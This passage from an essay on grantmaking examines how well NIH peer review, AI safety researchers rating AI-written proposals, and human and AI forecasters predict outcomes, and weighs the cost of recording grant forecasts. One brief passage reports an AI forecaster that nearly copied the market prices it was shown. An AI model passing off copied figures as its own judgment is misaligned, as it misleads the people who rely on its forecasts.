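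Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, examined 102,740 funded grants from 1980 to 2008 with percentiles of 20 or better. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, and those papers' citations up to 2013. The percentile accounted for only about 1% of the variation in productivity. In a random pair of grants, one from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better percentile only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible percentile, 0, 17% produced no citations.

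An earlier analysis of the same NIH data was more favorable to the review panels. It covered about 137,000 funded grants, including those with worse percentiles, and compared applicants in the same field and year. Grants with percentiles about ten points worse had 20% fewer citations. The difference was still 15% after accounting for the applicants' earlier publications, and adding their career stage, past grants and institution hardly changed it. The panels therefore seemed to know something about the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' CVs.

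The two results are compatible. The average grant in the larger sample received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% difference is about 44 citations, less than a tenth of the standard deviation. Panels can therefore be right on average but nearly useless for choosing between two good applications. Fang and colleagues also left out the weaker grants, which narrowed the range and makes any relationship look smaller. They accept that reviewers can distinguish the very best applications from the rest, and sound ones from seriously flawed ones.

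About 1% of the grants in the larger sample had percentiles worse than 50, but NIH staff funded them anyway. These grants did better than expected from their percentiles, which gives some support for letting well-informed staff overrule a panel, as judgment-based funders do. But we can't know how the applications with similar percentiles that staff didn't fund would have done.

Both analyses looked only at funded grants, partly because the money itself affects how much a scientist publishes. They therefore can't show whether the panels rejected many people who would have done better. Venture capital is unusual because rejected companies often raise money elsewhere and leave a public record. Even there, Jang and Kaplan found that a firm's ratings of founding teams predicted modest fundraising success but not larger success.

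Like a trusted expert's opinion, citations are a partly circular test of a bet on a researcher's reputation. A famous scientist may get both a better score from the panel and more citations from colleagues, whatever the quality of the work.

### Agreement about AI safety proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how far AI safety researchers agree about which research is worth doing. They had an AI model write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. Baig, Joren and Benton wanted to build a benchmark that tests whether AI models can judge proposals as experts do.

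When a researcher's first scores favored one proposal over another for the same research question, a researcher from the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement between the pairs was 49%. But it rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only the preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion.

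They then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimated that a human expert would agree with the benchmark's answer on these pairs 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

The 77% figure applies to cases chosen because somebody had a strong and clear preference. A fund manager also has to decide the other cases, for which the initial 53% is probably the better guide.

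Some disagreements came from simple mistakes. Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions and attributed 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to ignorance of earlier work. Larger shares came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave (23%) and from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently (21%). A second reading can fix the mistakes, but only the research results could settle the different expectations.

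Nobody carried out the proposals for the study, so it has no results from them. Baig and colleagues used human judgment as the correct answer because nothing better was available. Agreement between experts only loosely limits how accurate they can be. If two experts disagree about which of two proposals is better, exactly one of them is right. So if they agree 77% of the time, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 11.5%, if they are wrong whenever they agree, to 88.5%, if they are right whenever they agree.

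If two experts are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the range of possible accuracy narrows to a single figure. If each is right with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so 77% agreement implies an accuracy of about 87%, and 53% implies about 62%. But experts in a small field read the same papers and talk to the same people, so their errors are probably not independent. If they all overestimate the same technique, they will agree even though they are wrong.

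*TastyBench*, another test of AI models' research judgment, uses a later outcome instead of experts' preferences. It ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations and tests whether a model can predict which approaches will be fruitful. This avoids asking the same experts twice, but fashionable research also gains citations quickly.

An AI model wrote the proposals in the TASTE study, so the raters had to judge the ideas with no author's reputation to consider, and they found it hard. That could be an argument for betting on people instead, if a funder can judge people better than ideas. The study wasn't designed to test this.

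### A fair test

To test such a bet, a funder would first need to record how much each grant depends on reputation. An investigator could score the application as usual while a colleague scored a copy without the applicant's name or history. If the investigator gave 3.5 on the Long-Term Future Fund's scale from −5 to +5 and the colleague gave 1.5, reputation would account for roughly two points. The investigator could also estimate how likely they would be to fund the same plan from a stranger. Over many grants, the funder could see whether those with the largest gaps between the two scores did better or worse than the others.

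The forecasts should concern outputs that outsiders can judge without knowing who received a grant. For example, an investigator might give a 70% chance that, two years later, at least two of three outside researchers will prefer the grantee's best paper to one by an applicant the funder narrowly rejected. The funder would choose the judges before making the grant and remove the names from the papers. It could also ask the grantee in advance, as Beckstead did with MIRI, what verdicts to expect and which would be meaningful.

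Blinding would often be imperfect, since specialists may recognise a colleague's style or have already read the paper. The funder could ask judges to guess who wrote each paper, then analyse the papers they recognised separately. Qualified judges may also be hard to find. In 2016 Open Philanthropy found only one external reviewer for the paper on reflection.

The funder could follow applicants who just missed getting a grant, which would supply the comparison the NIH studies lacked. It would need to search for their work every year and count those who published nothing. A lottery among borderline applicants would help separate the effect of the money from the funder's skill in choosing people. Fang and colleagues suggest something similar for the NIH, and note that New Zealand's Health Research Council had used a lottery for one of its grant programmes. Comparing grantees only with one another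 would also isolate the funder's judgment, since all of them received money.

The test doesn't require a huge number of comparisons. Suppose trust is useful enough that judges prefer the grantee's work 65% of the time, rather than the 50% expected by chance. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the funder would need about 67 independent pairs. If the true figure were 60%, it would need about 153. This is far more manageable than testing forecasts of rare, very large successes, though it answers a narrower question.

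Finally, the investigator's forecasts should be compared with a simple rule based only on the applicant's past work. In the outside review of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2018 and 2019 grants, people who had already done similar work seemed to do better. A funder might therefore forecast a 70% chance of success for applicants who had completed a similar project and 45% for everyone else. Suppose 14 of 20 applicants in the first group succeeded, and 9 of 20 in the second. The rule would have a Brier score of 0.229. If investigators who knew the applicants personally scored 0.24 on the same grants, their inside knowledge would have made the forecasts worse.

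One person who read the full, unpublished version of that review usefully distinguished between having provided value before and seeming prestigious. The reader thought that groups that had already provided value went on to provide more. The reader found few of the results surprising and thought that anyone familiar with the grantees could have reached similar conclusions, but that is easier to believe after seeing how the grants turned out. A funder that wrote down both forecasts beforehand could check whether its trust in people adds any information beyond their past work.

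## Is recording and scoring grant forecasts worth the effort?

Recording and scoring grant forecasts is probably worth the effort, but mainly because it takes so little. The benefits are poorly documented, and there doesn't seem to be a published case of a funder making, refusing or changing a grant because of a grant forecast or an investigator's calibration record.

### What it costs

Open Philanthropy's investigators wrote about 460 forecasts a year between early 2016 and March 2022. Most took seconds or minutes to write, so a generous allowance of five minutes each comes to 38 hours a year. Open Philanthropy hasn't published how long resolving them takes. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues hired an expert forecaster to resolve 100 questions about public events carefully, which took an average of 13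 minutes each with some AI assistance. At that speed, resolving the roughly 220 grant forecasts that came due each year would take another 48 hours.

The whole exercise would then take one person a little over two weeks a year, not counting time spent maintaining the database. At $100 an hour, that is about $8,600. The exercise would be worth its cost if, once every ten years, it led the funder to move $1 million to a grant that did 10% more good.

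Better questions would take more time. At Habryka's rate of five to ten hours for a useful set of forecasts, 90 grants a year would take 450 to 900 hours, a quarter to half of a full-time job. Much of that work would fall to the grant investigators, who know the grantees, and Prieto described their time as the bottleneck for any improvement to the system. Asking an earlier grantee about a missed milestone would leave investigators less time for new applications. GiveWell faced a similar constraint and could spend more time on its lookbacks only as its team grew.

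Staff may try to raise their scores by choosing safer questions or grading more generously, and the harm from this is harder to estimate. A funder can limit it by using the scores only for feedback, but then staff have less reason to take them seriously.

### Staff doubts

Some Open Philanthropy staff didn't find the forecasts valuable, and Prieto gave two reasons. First, the forecasts were disconnected from decisions, because an investigator could fill in the table, win approval for the grant and never need the numbers again. Second, easily resolved questions often miss what matters most. For example, the case for a grant may depend on whether other researchers will start to take a neglected problem seriously, which is hard to turn into a precise question.

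Prieto also suggested that investigators might do better to spend less time on individual grants and more on broad questions of strategy. GiveWell has done something similar by collecting forecasts of US government spending on global health, as a percentage of 2024 financial year spending. For 2026, nine outside experts forecast 52%, as did a group of superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). Seven GiveWell staff members forecast 36%.

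A forecast like this can affect dozens of grants at once, because cuts in government aid change which health programmes most need money. This one was also very uncertain, with staff members' individual answers ranging from 10% to 80% and the superforecasters' rough 80% interval running from 18% to 73%. A funder will have too few questions this broad to check its calibration, so it would need the many small forecasts for that, even if each matters less.

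Broad forecasts can also take longer to organise. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a LessWrong discussion, the organiser of a yearly survey of AI forecasts reported spending 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition and guessed that helpers had spent another 20 to 60. Although hundreds of people take part each year, the organiser called running the survey a borderline decision. The survey was meant to show who forecasts well and how fast AI is moving relative to expectations, not to inform particular decisions.

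### Evidence for the benefits

The best evidence concerns calibration. Muehlhauser's 2016 review cited Hubbard Decision Research, a company that had trained more than 1,000 people since 2001. According to its founder, 80% of them achieved perfect calibration on trivia questions after a few hours. The founder also claimed the training predicted success in real forecasting, citing at least one controlled trial, but that trial was not randomized and the company sells the training. Tetlock's tournament provides stronger evidence, because the organisers randomly assigned the hour of training that improved accuracy.

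The oil company Royal Dutch Shell gave its geologists old exploration files with the results removed and asked them for the probability of striking oil at each site. The geologists are now reportedly well calibrated. A funder could copy this method by having new grant investigators read old write-ups and forecast what the grantees went on to do. The investigators could then learn the answers the same afternoon instead of two years later.

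Better calibration would have helped Open Philanthropy very little, because its main weakness was its low resolution score. Calibration training is therefore most useful for new investigators and for the few whose records show poor calibration.

Forecasts may also improve discussions. The executive director of the Swift Centre, a consultancy that helps organisations use forecasts, argued in *Why forecasting fails decision makers* that a forecast is most valuable when two people in the same room discover that their probabilities are 40 points apart and can work out why. The director also wrote that decision makers don't care whether a forecaster is 2% more accurate than a rival. The director sells forecasting services, but is also drawing on experience as a senior adviser at the British Treasury.

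Open Philanthropy's system was badly designed for revealing disagreements about a grant, because it recorded only the investigator's forecast. A disagreement would surface only if the person approving the grant happened to challenge the number. If that person wrote down a probability before seeing the investigator's, the two could discuss the largest gaps. This would add a few minutes of work per grant.

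GiveWell's lookbacks provide the clearest examples of the remaining benefits, judging grantees against expectations and holding the funder to account. Surveys of chlorine use led GiveWell to stop funding the dispensers while its 60% forecast about the same programme was still unresolved. Because of its review of the amoxicillin grant in Tanzania, GiveWell now judges grants for technical advice by looking harder at how the planned activities would remove specific bottlenecks, and at signs of likely success such as an existing relationship with the government. GiveWell could not have learned this from marking milestones "True" or "False".

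A reader of the Swift Centre director's post said that the EA Animal Welfare Fund, a sister fund of the Long-Term Future Fund, also forecasts its grants' outcomes, but didn't say what the fund had learned.

### The dispute of 2026

On February 25, 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It had just closed a call for projects on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, for which it had planned $8 million to $10 million in grants, according to its *Request for Proposals*. It would still evaluate the proposals but expected to fund fewer of them. Since the fund became inactive on March 30, Coefficient Giving has continued to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, including its AI fund. It gave no reason for the closure in either notice.

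In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market site Manifold, estimated that funders linked to effective altruism had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He could name results of other grants, such as hens freed from cages and families lifted out of poverty, but no decisions that forecasts had demonstrably improved. He compared forecasting to blockchain, whose enthusiasts look for problems it might solve. Most of the forecasting money had gone to platforms, research and software, whereas he would have expected people to pay for answers to important questions if the method were useful. He also argued against the field's defenders that hits-based giving, which bets on rare large successes, requires funders to stop when those successes don't arrive.

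The longest reply, *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, came from the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and has received large grants for it. The chief executive conceded that the field's impact had been "far from the dream" but argued that much of it was confidential, including advice to AI companies and national security officials. In one public example, forecasters in a tournament the institute ran predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top scores on most existing tests. Their prediction partly inspired the funder Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better tests, and its public write-up cites the tournament. The institute has also done commissioned research to inform Coefficient Giving's grants.

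Another commenter thought that research into the difficulty of growing meat from cells had plausibly improved the use of millions of dollars, because it made cage-free egg campaigns look better by comparison. A third doubted that this research had moved funders in the right direction. Even when a forecast changes a decision, it can take years to learn whether the change was an improvement.

Several critics of the post agreed with part of it. A staff member at Founders Pledge, speaking personally, thought that forecasting had more prestige than the evidence justified and that more precise calibration wasn't worthwhile, because no important institution acts differently on 63% than on 65%. But while investigating a grant to start a forecasting practice at a think tank, the staff member found that almost everyone consulted valued the process more than the numbers, because it made people ask useful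 questions and state their disagreements.

Abramovitch suggested that one could simply ask three smart people. A researcher involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, objected that the benefit of averaging several forecasts is itself a finding of forecasting research. In the platform's data, averaging cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and five forecasts were enough to get much of the benefit. Those forecasts were about social science studies, so the gain might be smaller for grants, but a funder could find out by having four colleagues each add a forecast to a sample of grant write-ups. The researcher was also planning a randomized trial of whether forecasts affect decisions, a kind of evidence that neither side had.

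Almost none of this concerned forecasts that a funder makes about its own grants. Abramovitch didn't discuss them, and most replies defended platforms, research or forecasts of AI progress. One commenter distinguished forecasts that a funder buys to guide its other giving, and thought they could be very valuable. The Swift Centre director complained that effective altruist organisations neglect structured forecasting in their own grantmaking. Abramovitch's demand for a demonstrably better decision is still a fair test of grant forecasts, and so far they don't meet it. But they need much less justification, because a few weeks of staff time a year costs a tiny fraction of $100 million.

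### Can AI systems do the work?

AI systems have made general forecasting very cheap. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes how the blogger Scott Alexander asked one in July 2026 about a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. The system read 212 sources and gave a 7% chance that such infections in the United States would halve by 2040. This took five minutes and $8, compared with weeks and tens of thousands of dollars for a human team. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The three forecasts are similar, which is reassuring but doesn't mean they are right. At $8 each, second opinions on the 460 forecasts Open Philanthropy makes each year would cost about $3,700.

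The accuracy of such opinions depends on the questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported an AI system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasts. By July 2026 several systems had reached that level, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But in the closely matched tournament that Wilson analysed, four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

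Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast*, pointing out that ForecastBench's human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, with little updating. It also noted that one earlier AI model had nearly copied the prediction market prices it was shown, with a correlation of 0.994. Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that no human or AI forecaster on ForecastBench had clearly beaten those prices.

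This objection matters more for grants than for elections. No market sets a price on whether a small charity will hire two researchers by March, so an AI system would have no market forecast to copy. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are skewed towards the shortest time horizons. By contrast, half of Open Philanthropy's forecasts were about outcomes more than two years away. AI systems might still do well on grant questions, especially if they could read the files, but nobody has published a test of this.

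Forecasts of research results are closer to what a science funder needs. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether AI models could predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. Some models slightly outperformed human experts, but the experts were much better at judging when their own predictions were reliable. They were right 80% of the time on the questions they considered most predictable and 5% of the time on those they considered least predictable. An investigator could use an AI forecast in such a field, but would have to judge separately whether the question was predictable.

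Researchers also train AI models to choose the better of two ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes 11,488 pairs of ideas, with the winner of each pair decided by scores on a standard test. Measuring how well people do this task takes a lot of expert time. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), five experts together spent over 45 minutes on each prediction. Grants to AI policy institutes and many grants for safety research have no such test scores, so a funder would struggle to train a model on its own past choices.

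### Writing and resolving the questions

AI systems could probably help more with the paperwork. Bosse and colleagues, who work at the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, used an AI system to generate 14,073 forecasting questions from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts. Separate AI checkers then rejected those they judged trivial, ambiguous or hard to resolve. An estimated 96% of the remaining 1,499 could be resolved. Expert forecasters accepted about three quarters of a sample, found 17% trivial or uninteresting, and considered 8% flawed.

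A funder could generate forecast questions from an investigator's write-up instead of a news article. The investigator would then choose from a list of proposed questions rather than start with an empty table, which would save time and make it harder to avoid the question the grant depends on. An AI checker could also have caught the missing deadlines in the two sample forecasts about farm animal campaigns.

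The same system resolved about 95% of its questions correctly, but it annulled too few. A human found that three of 100 sampled questions should have been annulled, and the system caught only one. The main model tended to take search results at face value, and it might do the same with a grantee's progress report. The system could still provide a useful second reading of unclear cases, since it would have no stake in the investigator's score. It could also resolve overdue forecasts if someone had already asked the grantee what happened.

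Confidentiality is a smaller obstacle to using an AI system than to using outside experts, but it still matters. Coefficient Giving listed avoiding "the risk of leaking sensitive information" as an advantage of AI forecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive expects decision makers to upload confidential documents. A system that searches the web while reading a grant file could still reveal a grantee's plans through its search terms. A funder could use a model inside its own secure systems to draft questions and to resolve forecasts from a grantee's reports, since neither task needs web access. Forecasting from the grant file alone would be equally safe, but probably less accurate than forecasting with web searches.

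In the closest published example of AI systems forecasting grant outcomes, FutureSearch used public proposals for 18 AI safety projects that were each seeking between $50,000 and $2.9 million on July 31, 2026. It made three forecasts of the same outcome for each project, assuming that a donor gave nothing, part of the remaining amount, or all of it. The differences between these forecasts estimate the donation's effect, which ordinary milestone forecasts leave out, but only one of the three can ever be resolved. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, the company's post, cautions donors that warning signs about an applicant get too little attention if they barely affect the forecast outcome.

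No funder appears to have reported using AI to forecast its own grants' outcomes or to resolve its forecasts, but some have tried it on related tasks. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2026) describes a five-month trial of AI as a critical reviewer of its research. Wagh and Hanna's *The future of grant making* reports on a test of an AI system for screening applications at MIT Solve, which supports social entrepreneurs. The system was most reliable on objective criteria.
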